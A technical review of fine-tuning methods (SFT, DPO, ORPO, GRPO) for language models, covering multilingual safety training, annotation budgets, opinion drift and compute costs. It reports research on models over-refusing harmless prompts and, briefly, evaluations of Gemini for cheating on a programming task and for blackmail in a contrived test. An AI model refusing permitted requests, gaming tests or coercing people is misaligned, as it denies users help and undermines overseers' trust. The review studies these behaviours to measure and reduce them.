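Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, the "gold" data, and left the other 7,000 uncorrected. Gemini judged the model's answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Helpfulness and language quality are scored from 0 to 1, and the quality scores are for answers to harmful prompts.

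| Training | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, gold data | 40.5 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO, gold data | 11.0 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 11.0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Adding DPO cut over-refusal from 40.5% to 11.0%. Lemofouet and colleagues also report a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts for every model in the table, but their measure counts any answer the judge called safe as a refusal, and incoherent answers are usually safe. When a user asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, the DPO model trained on gold data invented facts about the shop's history instead of refusing.

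Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. They attribute the poor Hausa to the fact that DPO rewards one answer relative to another, which gives no incentive for fluent language. This plausibly explains why DPO would not improve fluency, since both answers in a pair went through the same translation process, but it doesn't explain why DPO erased the fluency that SFT had added.

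The DPO models ended close to the untuned model on all of these measures. Their published answers also look alike, and both replied to one short Hausa question in Chinese. The DPO data, as described, had no pairs that preferred a helpful answer to a refusal, so the data would not directly discourage over-refusal. The simplest explanation is that DPO undid most of the effects of the SFT stage, including its excess refusals.

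The machine-translated data helped SFT a great deal but barely helped DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both answers were safe. Such pairs carry little information about when to refuse, but SFT can still learn phrasing from them.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built training data closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. A language model replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with a labelled slot, such as one for an illicit substance, and translates the resulting template. Filling the slot with a harmful or harmless item produces prompts with nearly the same wording but different correct responses. The training data cover 44 languages.

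The researchers ran SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless versions of the harmful prompts, and general instruction data. They then ran DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model. The table gives percentages for three models that were already instruction-tuned. The figures for harmful answers and matched harmless prompts come from a held-out multilingual test built from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. OR-Bench separately tests over-refusal, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

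| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, matched prompts | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | None | 10.3 | 10.3 | 82.6 | 63.3 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 50.3 |
| | SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 21.5 | 2.7 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| | SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 75.6 |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 84.0 |
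| | SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 67.9 |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 | 68.5 |

SFT produced most of the drop in harmful answers. It also increased over-refusal on the matched prompts, and DPO then reversed much or all of that increase. This is the best evidence for a preference stage in safety training, and it came from prompts near the boundary and pairs that the model wrote itself. Both the prompts and the pairs differed from those in the Arabic experiment, so it's unclear which change made DPO more useful. The experiment also had no run that used the extra training for more SFT.

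DPO did worse on OR-Bench, where it raised over-refusal for Apertus and almost doubled it for Olmo. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts are actually harmful, but those prompts can't account for all of Olmo's 23-point rise. A gain on harmless prompts that resemble the training data may not extend to other harmless prompts.

The matched prompts have labelling problems too. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened request still read as harmful, so the measured over-refusal rate on these prompts is probably higher than the true rate.

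SFT also lowered the models' GSM8K scores by 7 to 16 points, and DPO recovered about a point or less. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data caused the drop, so it may be due more to the data mixture than to refusal training.

### Earlier comparisons that measured only harm

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues compared SFT on the chosen answers from preference pairs with SFT followed by DPO on the same pairs. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's Aya 23 and tested it in six languages. Safety prompts made up 15% of the 35,457 training examples. Two other models answered each safety prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer, so a pair did not necessarily contain a refusal and a harmful reply.

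SFT reduced harmful answers by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. On general requests, SFT alone beat the starting model in 67.4% of comparisons, and the combination did so in 71%. DPO without the SFT stage did worse on both measures.

Human raters also found SFT alone slightly safer than SFT followed by DPO. They judged 25.6% of its answers harmful, against 30.5% after SFT and DPO and 56.7% for the starting model. GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order but found about half as much harm, with figures of 11.2%, 14.4% and 30.8%. DPO did better than SFT when the safety data covered only harms specific to one culture. In that case, 8.0% of answers to prompts about widely recognized harms were harmful after DPO, compared with 11.0% after SFT.

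Aakanksha and colleagues did not report an over-refusal rate. A win rate on general requests would reveal blanket refusal, but it could easily miss a model that refuses sensitive medical or legal questions.

Shi and colleagues found that how much DPO helps depends on the preference pairs. They trained Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter instruction model, on Anthropic's human comparisons and on their own data, and GPT-4 judged whether its answers to 900 prompts were safe. Before this training, 39.6% of the answers were safe. On Anthropic's data, SFT raised the share to 70.9%, and DPO then raised it only to 71.8%. On their own data, SFT raised it to 68.8%, and DPO then raised it to 85.9%.

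They suspect that one model wrote both answers in most of Anthropic's pairs, which made the answers too similar to teach much. In their own pairs, GPT-4 wrote the refusals, and the rejected answers were harmful posts people had written online. This fits the delta-learning result that DPO needs a clear quality gap between the two answers, but it also shows that a useful rejected answer doesn't have to come from the model being trained.

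They also reported no over-refusal rate, which matters because a test that measures only harm can favor uninformative refusals. When they replaced GPT-4's refusals with a single stock apology, the trained model's harmlessness score rose from 85.9% to 95.0%. The models trained on each kind of refusal both scored slightly higher than the untuned Alpaca on a general conversation test, which is some reassurance. The model trained on Anthropic's data fell from 4.43 to 3.03 out of 10 on the same test and declined harmless requests such as imagining life as a tree.

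*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) reports a smaller comparison on OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters. A reward model rated 42% of answers harmless before training, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO alone and 44% after both. According to the abstract, the combination did best on every measure, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness. The test had only 50 harmful prompts, so the gap between 48% and 44% is two prompts. SFT also trained for two epochs and DPO for one, and DPO adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The result therefore can't show which method works better for harmlessness.

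### From Constitutional AI to reasoning about rules

Large developers have mostly combined the two methods. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) began with a model trained only to be helpful, which answered harmful prompts freely. In the supervised stage, the model criticized each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then ran SFT on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

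In the reinforcement-learning stage, the SFT model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the SFT model to score higher on it. This made the model more harmless than SFT alone had. Anthropic wanted the model to explain its objections instead of evading the question, but too much reinforcement learning led to stock phrases of reassurance in many replies.

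Meta began safety training for Llama 2 (2023) with SFT on demonstrations written by annotators. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model's own answers were good enough to compare, so Meta switched to RLHF with a separate safety reward model for the rest of the safety training. Adding more safety data left average helpfulness stable and almost never made the model refuse ordinary requests, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts chosen to look risky rose from 15% to 27%.

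Meta replaced RLHF with DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 and tracked both harmful answers and over-refusal. Its SFT and DPO data both mixed harmful prompts with borderline ones that deserved help. Meta found that pairs taught the distinction best when the model's internal representations of the two answers were nearly unrelated. Razin and colleagues had a comparable result on a safety task, where they filtered out pairs with similar answers to prevent likelihood displacement.

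More recent work trains models to reason about written rules before they answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, used SFT on examples whose reasoning cites a safety policy, then reinforcement learning. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to make such examples. Several copies of an open model take turns extending and correcting the reasoning about how five policies apply to a prompt, and another copy removes repetitive or misleading steps. SFT on the results made two 7-billion-parameter models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training, with little increase in over-refusal.

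Unlike a bare refusal, this kind of SFT data includes the reason one request is acceptable and a similar one is not. Kumarage and colleagues also describe a way to make DPO pairs, in which an extra model adds misleading beliefs to the reasoning to produce clearly worse rejected answers.

In 2025 OpenAI introduced a method it called safe completions. The method rewards answers for being safe and useful, so a model can give the harmless part of what a user asked for, rather than only refusing or complying fully. This makes the refusal rate a poorer measure of safety.

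### Which findings carry over to large models?

The direct comparisons between SFT and DPO in this section used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the evidence for larger models is indirect. The finding most likely to hold for them is that refusals spread to harmless prompts. This effect comes from the training data under either loss, and it appeared in all five models of the Arabic study. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters showed a milder version on borderline prompts.

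Larger models probably need less correction. Meta reported that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter model to get comparable results, and that larger models were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. But when Neuwinger and colleagues tested two Apertus models from the same release on translated harmful prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 13.0% of them and the 8-billion-parameter model to 10.1%. The larger model refused fewer harmless prompts, 5.3% against 10.2%.

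DPO's effect on over-refusal can't be assumed to hold for another model without a test, because it changed direction between models of similar size trained on the same data. The best refusal ratio for SFT also varied between models. The Hausa result is the least likely to transfer, because it depends on a model that could barely write Hausa and could score as safe by being incoherent, which a larger model fluent in Hausa could not do.

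Results from one language also transfer unevenly to others. Zbib and colleagues trained on Modern Standard Arabic and then tested on Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. SFT raised refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts in every model, but only to between 35% and 89%, short of the 90% target. Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained on dozens of languages, saw nearly as much improvement in languages missing from the training data as in those included. Testing only in English can miss harmful answers in other languages. The untuned 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts but gave them to 13.7% of the translated ones.

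## Does preference optimization need a supervised stage first?

A pretrained model usually needs some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO, but often only a little. In the largest study of this question, spending a tenth of the annotation budget on SFT prevented most of the problems DPO had when it started from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning can work without SFT if a program can check the answers and the model already gets some of them right. SFT also seems to set many of the opinions and behaviors that persist after preference training.

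### What DPO cannot do alone

A pretrained model often doesn't answer the question it is given. Suppose it gives a good answer A with probability 1%, a worse answer B with probability 1%, and other text C, such as a further question or a one-word guess, 98% of the time. As in the earlier three-answer example, a DPO step on A and B leaves C's logit unchanged. The table compares the results of running DPO to a margin of 6 from this model and from one where SFT has already made A and B common.

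| Model | A (good) | B (worse) | C (other text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Pretrained, then DPO | 17% | 0.04% | 83% |
| After SFT | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After SFT, then DPO | 97% | 0.2% | 2% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it depends only on the margin. SFT takes probability away from C, and DPO then only has to separate A and B. In a real network, DPO also changes C, but the loss doesn't control how.

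The supervised stage also supplies the reference model. DPO and RLHF penalize distance from this model, so if it rarely gives a proper answer, the penalty discourages the change the developer wants.

Developers who sample preference pairs from the model itself need it to write answers worth comparing. If 2% of its replies are proper answers, both replies in a pair are proper answers only 0.04% of the time. If 80% are, both are proper answers 64% of the time.

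### Supervised training without a preference

If SFT mainly teaches the model what an answer looks like, it shouldn't matter much whether the examples are the better answers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, provide a partial test. They wanted to hide which answer each person had preferred, while treating the prompts and answers as public. Ordinary SFT on the chosen answers would reveal those preferences, so they trained on both answers equally:

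$$L_{\text{PrivSFT}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

This loss is the same if the two answers are swapped, so it doesn't depend on which one was preferred. In the earlier example, where A, B and C had probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes them to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.32. With enough steps, A and B would each approach 0.50 and C would approach 0.

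DPO then has to teach the preference, and Jiang and colleagues made this harder by adding noise for privacy. Flipping a label changes the DPO gradient only along the difference between the two answers' log-probability gradients, so they randomize only the weight on that difference. At their stricter privacy setting, a pair with zero margin gets a weight of $+2.04\beta$ with probability 62% and $-2.04\beta$ with probability 38%, instead of the usual $0.5\beta$. The average is still $0.5\beta$, but initially nearly four updates in ten push towards the rejected answer.

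The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the private model's answers to those of a model that had gone through ordinary SFT and DPO.

| Model | Anthropic's dialogues | Summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 40.2% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.7% | 43.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.7% | 47.2% | 49.6% |

The private models lost every comparison, with an average win rate of 46.5%. Both changes probably hurt them, so giving up the preference in the SFT stage may have done little harm by itself. A run with PrivSFT and ordinary DPO would measure that effect directly. Pythia is the most informative of the three models because the other two were already instruction-tuned and could answer prompts. With Pythia, the private recipe nearly matched the ordinary one on two datasets but fell clearly behind on Anthropic's dialogues, where some rejected answers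 are harmful and make poor training examples.

### Dividing an annotation budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and preference training. They made more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest as preference pairs for DPO.

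The researchers trained and tested each model on one task at a time: summarizing forum posts, giving helpful replies, following checkable instructions or solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o compared the summaries and replies with reference answers, and the other two tasks had automatic scores.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, results improved as the share of preference pairs rose, as long as some SFT examples remained. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 SFT examples and 3,750 preference pairs did about as well as 15,000 SFT examples and 5,000 pairs, so most of the extra SFT examples added little.

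Mathematics benefited least from the second stage. Raghavendra and colleagues note that even the best split between the two stages gave only modest gains over SFT alone on some analytical tasks. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on correct answers alone gives most of the improvement on reasoning tasks.

They also never used the same prompt in both stages, because doing so had hurt results in early experiments. Many developers reuse prompts, since the usual recipe runs SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the same pairs. Developers who follow that recipe may therefore get less from the preference stage than these results suggest.

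### The cold start on mathematics

When Raghavendra and colleagues gave SFT none of the budget, they ran into what they call the cold-start problem. DPO on pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough preference pairs, the 8B model improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved all three models steadily.

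They then kept the total at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. The larger share raised results on GSM8K by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. They found the same pattern when they replaced DPO with KTO.

To find out why, they read 50 of the 8B model's GSM8K answers after each kind of training. The system message asked for numbered steps and a final line containing only the answer. The pretrained model often ignored these instructions and replied with a bare number or phrase. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote more steps but didn't learn the format or become much more accurate. The average answer lengths show the same problem.

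| Training | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| Average in the training data | 457 |

One question asks for the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one at $33 and the other at twice that price. The pretrained model answered $200. After DPO alone, it began a list of steps and then repeated one meaningless line. After SFT alone, it wrote neat steps but subtracted the $5 and got $94. After both, it got the correct answer, $104. In this example, SFT taught the model the format, and either DPO or the extra training corrected the arithmetic.

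The source of the pairs probably made the cold start look worse. The answers in the mathematics pairs came from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint already fine-tuned on 1,000 SFT examples. The Llama run with a 10% share for SFT therefore began DPO from a model much like the one that generated the pairs, while the run without SFT trained on answers that its starting model would rarely generate. Earlier experiments showed that DPO works better when the answers resemble the model's own. The DPO-only run's budget also left out the SFT stage needed to produce the pairs.

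The training settings may have contributed too. The researchers ran DPO at a tenth of SFT's learning rate, which suits refinement better than learning a new format. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices.

### What lowering β changes

Raghavendra and colleagues also reduced $\beta$ when training the pretrained model directly. Lower values gave slightly better mathematics scores with both 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. The researchers conclude that a weaker penalty lets the model move away from its tendency to answer without steps.

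The gradient weight on a pair with margin $m$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At a margin of 20, the weight has fallen to 24% of its initial value with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 90% with $\beta = 0.01$, so a smaller $\beta$ keeps training on pairs for longer. But the step in the three-answer example leaves C's logit unchanged at any $\beta$, which may be why the gains were small compared with those from 1,000 SFT examples.

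### What the examples cost

Comparing datasets by number of examples assumes that an SFT answer and a preference label cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues instead used their actual costs from February 2025, when they generated the mathematics data with GPT-4o. An SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. At those prices, $10 would buy 1,000 SFT examples and 7,000 preference labels, or about 4,300 SFT examples and no labels.

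Human annotation costs hundreds of times more, and the cost difference between SFT examples and preference labels is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for an SFT example and $0.67 for a preference label. They summarize the ratio of SFT to preference cost as between 1:1 and 2:1, but the figures give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. A preference label could therefore cost slightly more than a written answer, even though comparing two answers is easier than writing one.

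When the results for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following were replotted with price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, the best use of money after a first round of SFT was, in most cases, more preference data. Spending more on SFT was better only when the budget was small or an SFT answer was much cheaper than a preference label.

These prices leave out some costs. The preference price covers GPT-4o's judgement but not generating the answers it judges. Raghavendra and colleagues also ignore the cost of training, which they put at about $0.00001 per example. Their figures, an hour on a $1.75-an-hour GPU for 10,000 examples, actually give $0.00018 per example. This is about a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o label and still negligible compared with the price of human annotation.

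The study covers only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and methods that train on fixed data. Methods that generate new answers during training, such as PPO, have different costs, and the best way to divide a budget might be different for them.

### Merging the two stages

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the two stages in one loss. As Alfano and colleagues write it, with the sign reversed so that training lowers it, the loss is

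$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_c)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss, and the second compares the preferred answer with the rejected one. Alfano and colleagues show that a comparison of this kind follows from using a uniform reference model, which gives every answer the same probability. The reference probabilities of the two answers then cancel, so ORPO doesn't need a reference model.

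ORPO should avoid the cold start in the example with 1% for A, 1% for B and 98% for C. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, the first ORPO step lowers C's logit by 0.98, as much as SFT does, whereas DPO leaves it unchanged. The effects of ORPO's preference term on C cancel out, so the decrease comes entirely from its SFT term, which takes the place of a separate supervised stage.

Because of its SFT term, ORPO also needs chosen answers that are worth imitating. On pairs of weak answers like those in the delta-learning experiments, it would probably lose at least part of DPO's advantage. ORPO also needs a pair for every example, whereas a two-stage recipe can use cheaper single answers for SFT.

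Alfano and colleagues propose switching gradually from SFT to preference optimization. Their loss, temporally aware mirror preference optimization, gives the SFT term the weight $1 - a_t$ and the comparison term the weight $a_t$, where $a_t$ increases during training. If $a_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 1, the SFT term still has 75% of the weight a quarter of the way through training. They developed the idea from experiments with simulated robots and report that it significantly outperformed existing methods on a language-model task. The controlled version of DPO described earlier has a similar schedule.

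### When DPO works without a supervised stage

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that skipping SFT barely hurt performance. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

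| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be noise. The near tie is expected from the form of the losses. There are only two labels, so their probabilities add up to one. If $z$ is the log-odds of the correct label, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, and it becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. The two losses would be identical at $\beta = 1$, but Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$. The cold start also can't occur, because there is no third answer to hold the remaining probability. The result applies to classification and is little evidence about models that write open-ended answers.

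In their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning reached 89.24% after three epochs of SFT and the best LoRA setting reached 86.34%. This gap was larger than any between the training losses. DPO also helped more after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, raising accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%. If larger models behave the same way, some of the benefit that Raghavendra and colleagues found from a second stage in their budget study may be specific to LoRA.

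### Reinforcement learning from a pretrained model

DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage in DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model learned to reason at length, which shows that a supervised stage is not always necessary. Several of the reasoning experiments described earlier also started from pretrained models.

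GRPO can do this because it trains on the model's own replies, so irrelevant text counts as a wrong answer and gets a negative weight. DPO on a fixed dataset trains on such a reply only if someone has put it in a pair.

But the model must sometimes succeed. If it solves a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight samples has only an 8% chance of containing a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from a GRPO group without one. If it solves the question in 25% of its attempts, the chance rises to 90%. Skipping SFT is therefore more realistic for a large pretrained model, or one trained on a lot of mathematics, than for a small general one.

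Reinforcement learning also didn't teach R1-Zero to write well. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, with a short SFT stage on long worked solutions. Checking the final answer doesn't reward readable reasoning, but a small number of examples can teach it.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

The supervised stage can have lasting, unintended effects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when models acquire opinions on contested subjects. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each at checkpoints throughout training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and found 92% agreement.

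They ran SFT on pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share and raised the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

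Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on standard preference data with PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows the change in the share of supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for DPO's supportive share but less so for SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change. They explain the small changes by saying that the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets mostly take the same position and differ in style, so the pairs contain little information about opinions.

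To test this, they had a larger model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's supportive share on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. So preference training can change a model's opinions if the two answers in each pair express different ones, but the result depends on the method and on the opinions the model held after SFT.

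Bhatia and colleagues attribute DPO's partial shift to a gradient that is strongest when the reference model already favours the chosen answer. But DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, $\beta/2$. A simpler explanation is that DPO adds its margin to the starting log-odds, as in the calibration example. If a model has only two possible stances, a margin of 3 raises a stance's probability from 30% to 90%, but from 5% to only 51%.

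They also report that a smaller $\beta$ kept DPO closer to the SFT model, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty in DPO's objective but also makes the initial gradient larger. Which effect is stronger may depend on the optimizer and the length of training, so developers need to test $\beta$ in their own setup.

Evidence from much larger models also suggests that the supervised stage is important. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. The team compared these SFT-only models with the released ones, which had also gone through later training such as reinforcement learning. They scored much alike on tests of harmful answers, over-refusal, cheating on a programming task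 and choices in ethical dilemmas.

The team does not extend the finding to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison shows only that Gemini's later training changed these behaviours little, not what reinforcement learning could do to them. A developer who wanted to change them could choose rewards or preference pairs for that purpose, as Bhatia and colleagues did with opinions.

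Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering examples with undesirable properties out of the supervised data often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied traits in SFT-only Gemini, including negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

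## How much computation and memory does each method need?

SFT uses the fewest computing resources of these methods. On the same prompts, DPO needs two to three times as much computation, but hardly any more memory if the trainer stores the reference model's log-probabilities. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO also have to sample answers, and sampling took about half to more than nine-tenths of the time in most measurements. For small models, paying for a stronger model to write or judge the training data can cost more than the training.

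### Training on an answer and sampling one

Training on an existing answer takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the probability of every token. The backward pass computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. The hardware can process all the tokens of an answer at once because the whole text already exists.

Sampling needs about as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, but the model has to finish each token before starting the next, so a 500-token answer takes 500 sequential steps. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main reason training on fresh answers is slow. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory speed is the limit because the hardware has to load the model's weights repeatedly during generation.

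### A count for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts with 500-token answers. The count below makes these assumptions:

- Every method goes through the prompts once, and all models are the same size. Prompt tokens don't count. Prompts of 100 tokens would add 20% to the forward and backward passes.
- A backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass. A sampled token needs as much arithmetic as one token in a forward pass.
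- The preference pairs already exist. Plain SFT trains on the chosen answers, and SFT with quality labels trains on both answers.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and GRPO sample four answers per prompt, as in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. A program checks the answers and finds one in four correct. RFT trains on the correct ones, and GRPO trains on all four with a KL penalty.
- PPO samples one answer per prompt and trains on it once, as Ivison and colleagues did. A reward model scores the answer, and the reference model supplies the KL penalty. A value model, which predicts the eventual reward of an unfinished answer, trains alongside the main model.

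The table gives token counts in millions. The total counts a token once if it is sampled or only passed forward, and three times if it is passed forward and backward. The last column assumes that sampling one token takes as long as passing ten tokens forward.

| Method | Sampled | Forward only | Forward and backward | Total | Total with slow sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
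| SFT with quality labels | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| DPO | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| RFT | 20 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 215 |
| PPO | 5 | 15 | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| GRPO | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 280 |

RFT has the same loss as SFT but needs far more computation. It needs only 35% of GRPO's arithmetic, but it takes 77% of GRPO's time if sampling is slow, because both methods sample 20 million tokens. The saving in arithmetic also shrinks as the model improves. If 80% of the answers are correct, RFT trains on 16 million tokens instead of 5 million, and its total arithmetic rises from 35 to 68 units. Using a reward model instead of the checking program would add another 20 units.

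PPO's total of 50 leaves out training the reward model. One pass over the 10,000 pairs would process another 10 million tokens forward and backward, raising the total to 80. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion-parameter one would also raise the computation for scoring from 5 to 27. When Ivison and colleagues made this change while training a 13-billion-parameter model, the average score rose by only 0.6 points.

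DPO appears to need little computation here partly because the pairs already exist. If the developer sampled both answers in each pair from the model being trained, DPO would also need 10 million sampled tokens. Choosing each pair from 64 answers, as in the *CROCO* experiments, would take 320 million tokens.

### Removing DPO's second model from memory

A simple implementation of DPO keeps the reference model in memory beside the one in training. Regrouping the terms of the margin shows that this is unnecessary:

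$$m = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The second bracket stays the same throughout training because the reference model and the answers are fixed. The trainer can compute it once per pair, save it and then remove the reference model from memory. The bracket is a single number, so 10,000 pairs need only 40 kilobytes at four bytes each.

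Storing the number also saves computation when training makes several passes over the data, as when Ivison and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs. In the example, the reference model would process 30 million tokens over three epochs without storage and 10 million with it, so storage cuts the total from 120 million to 100 million.

PPO and GRPO can't reuse stored values in this way because they train on new answers at every step. If they use a KL penalty, the reference model must process each new answer. DPO on freshly sampled pairs has the same problem.

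Counting models also exaggerates the differences in memory, because a frozen model takes much less space than one in training. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB. Training it in a common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB. This memory holds two copies of the weights at different precision, the gradients, and the two running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps.

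| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, RFT | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored log-probabilities | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |

DPO's second model adds about 13% to the memory SFT needs, while PPO needs more than twice as much as SFT. These figures leave out the intermediate results that the forward pass keeps for the backward pass. DPO needs twice as much memory for those as SFT with the same number of prompts per batch, though smaller batches can reduce this. GRPO may also need another copy of the weights if separate software does the sampling.

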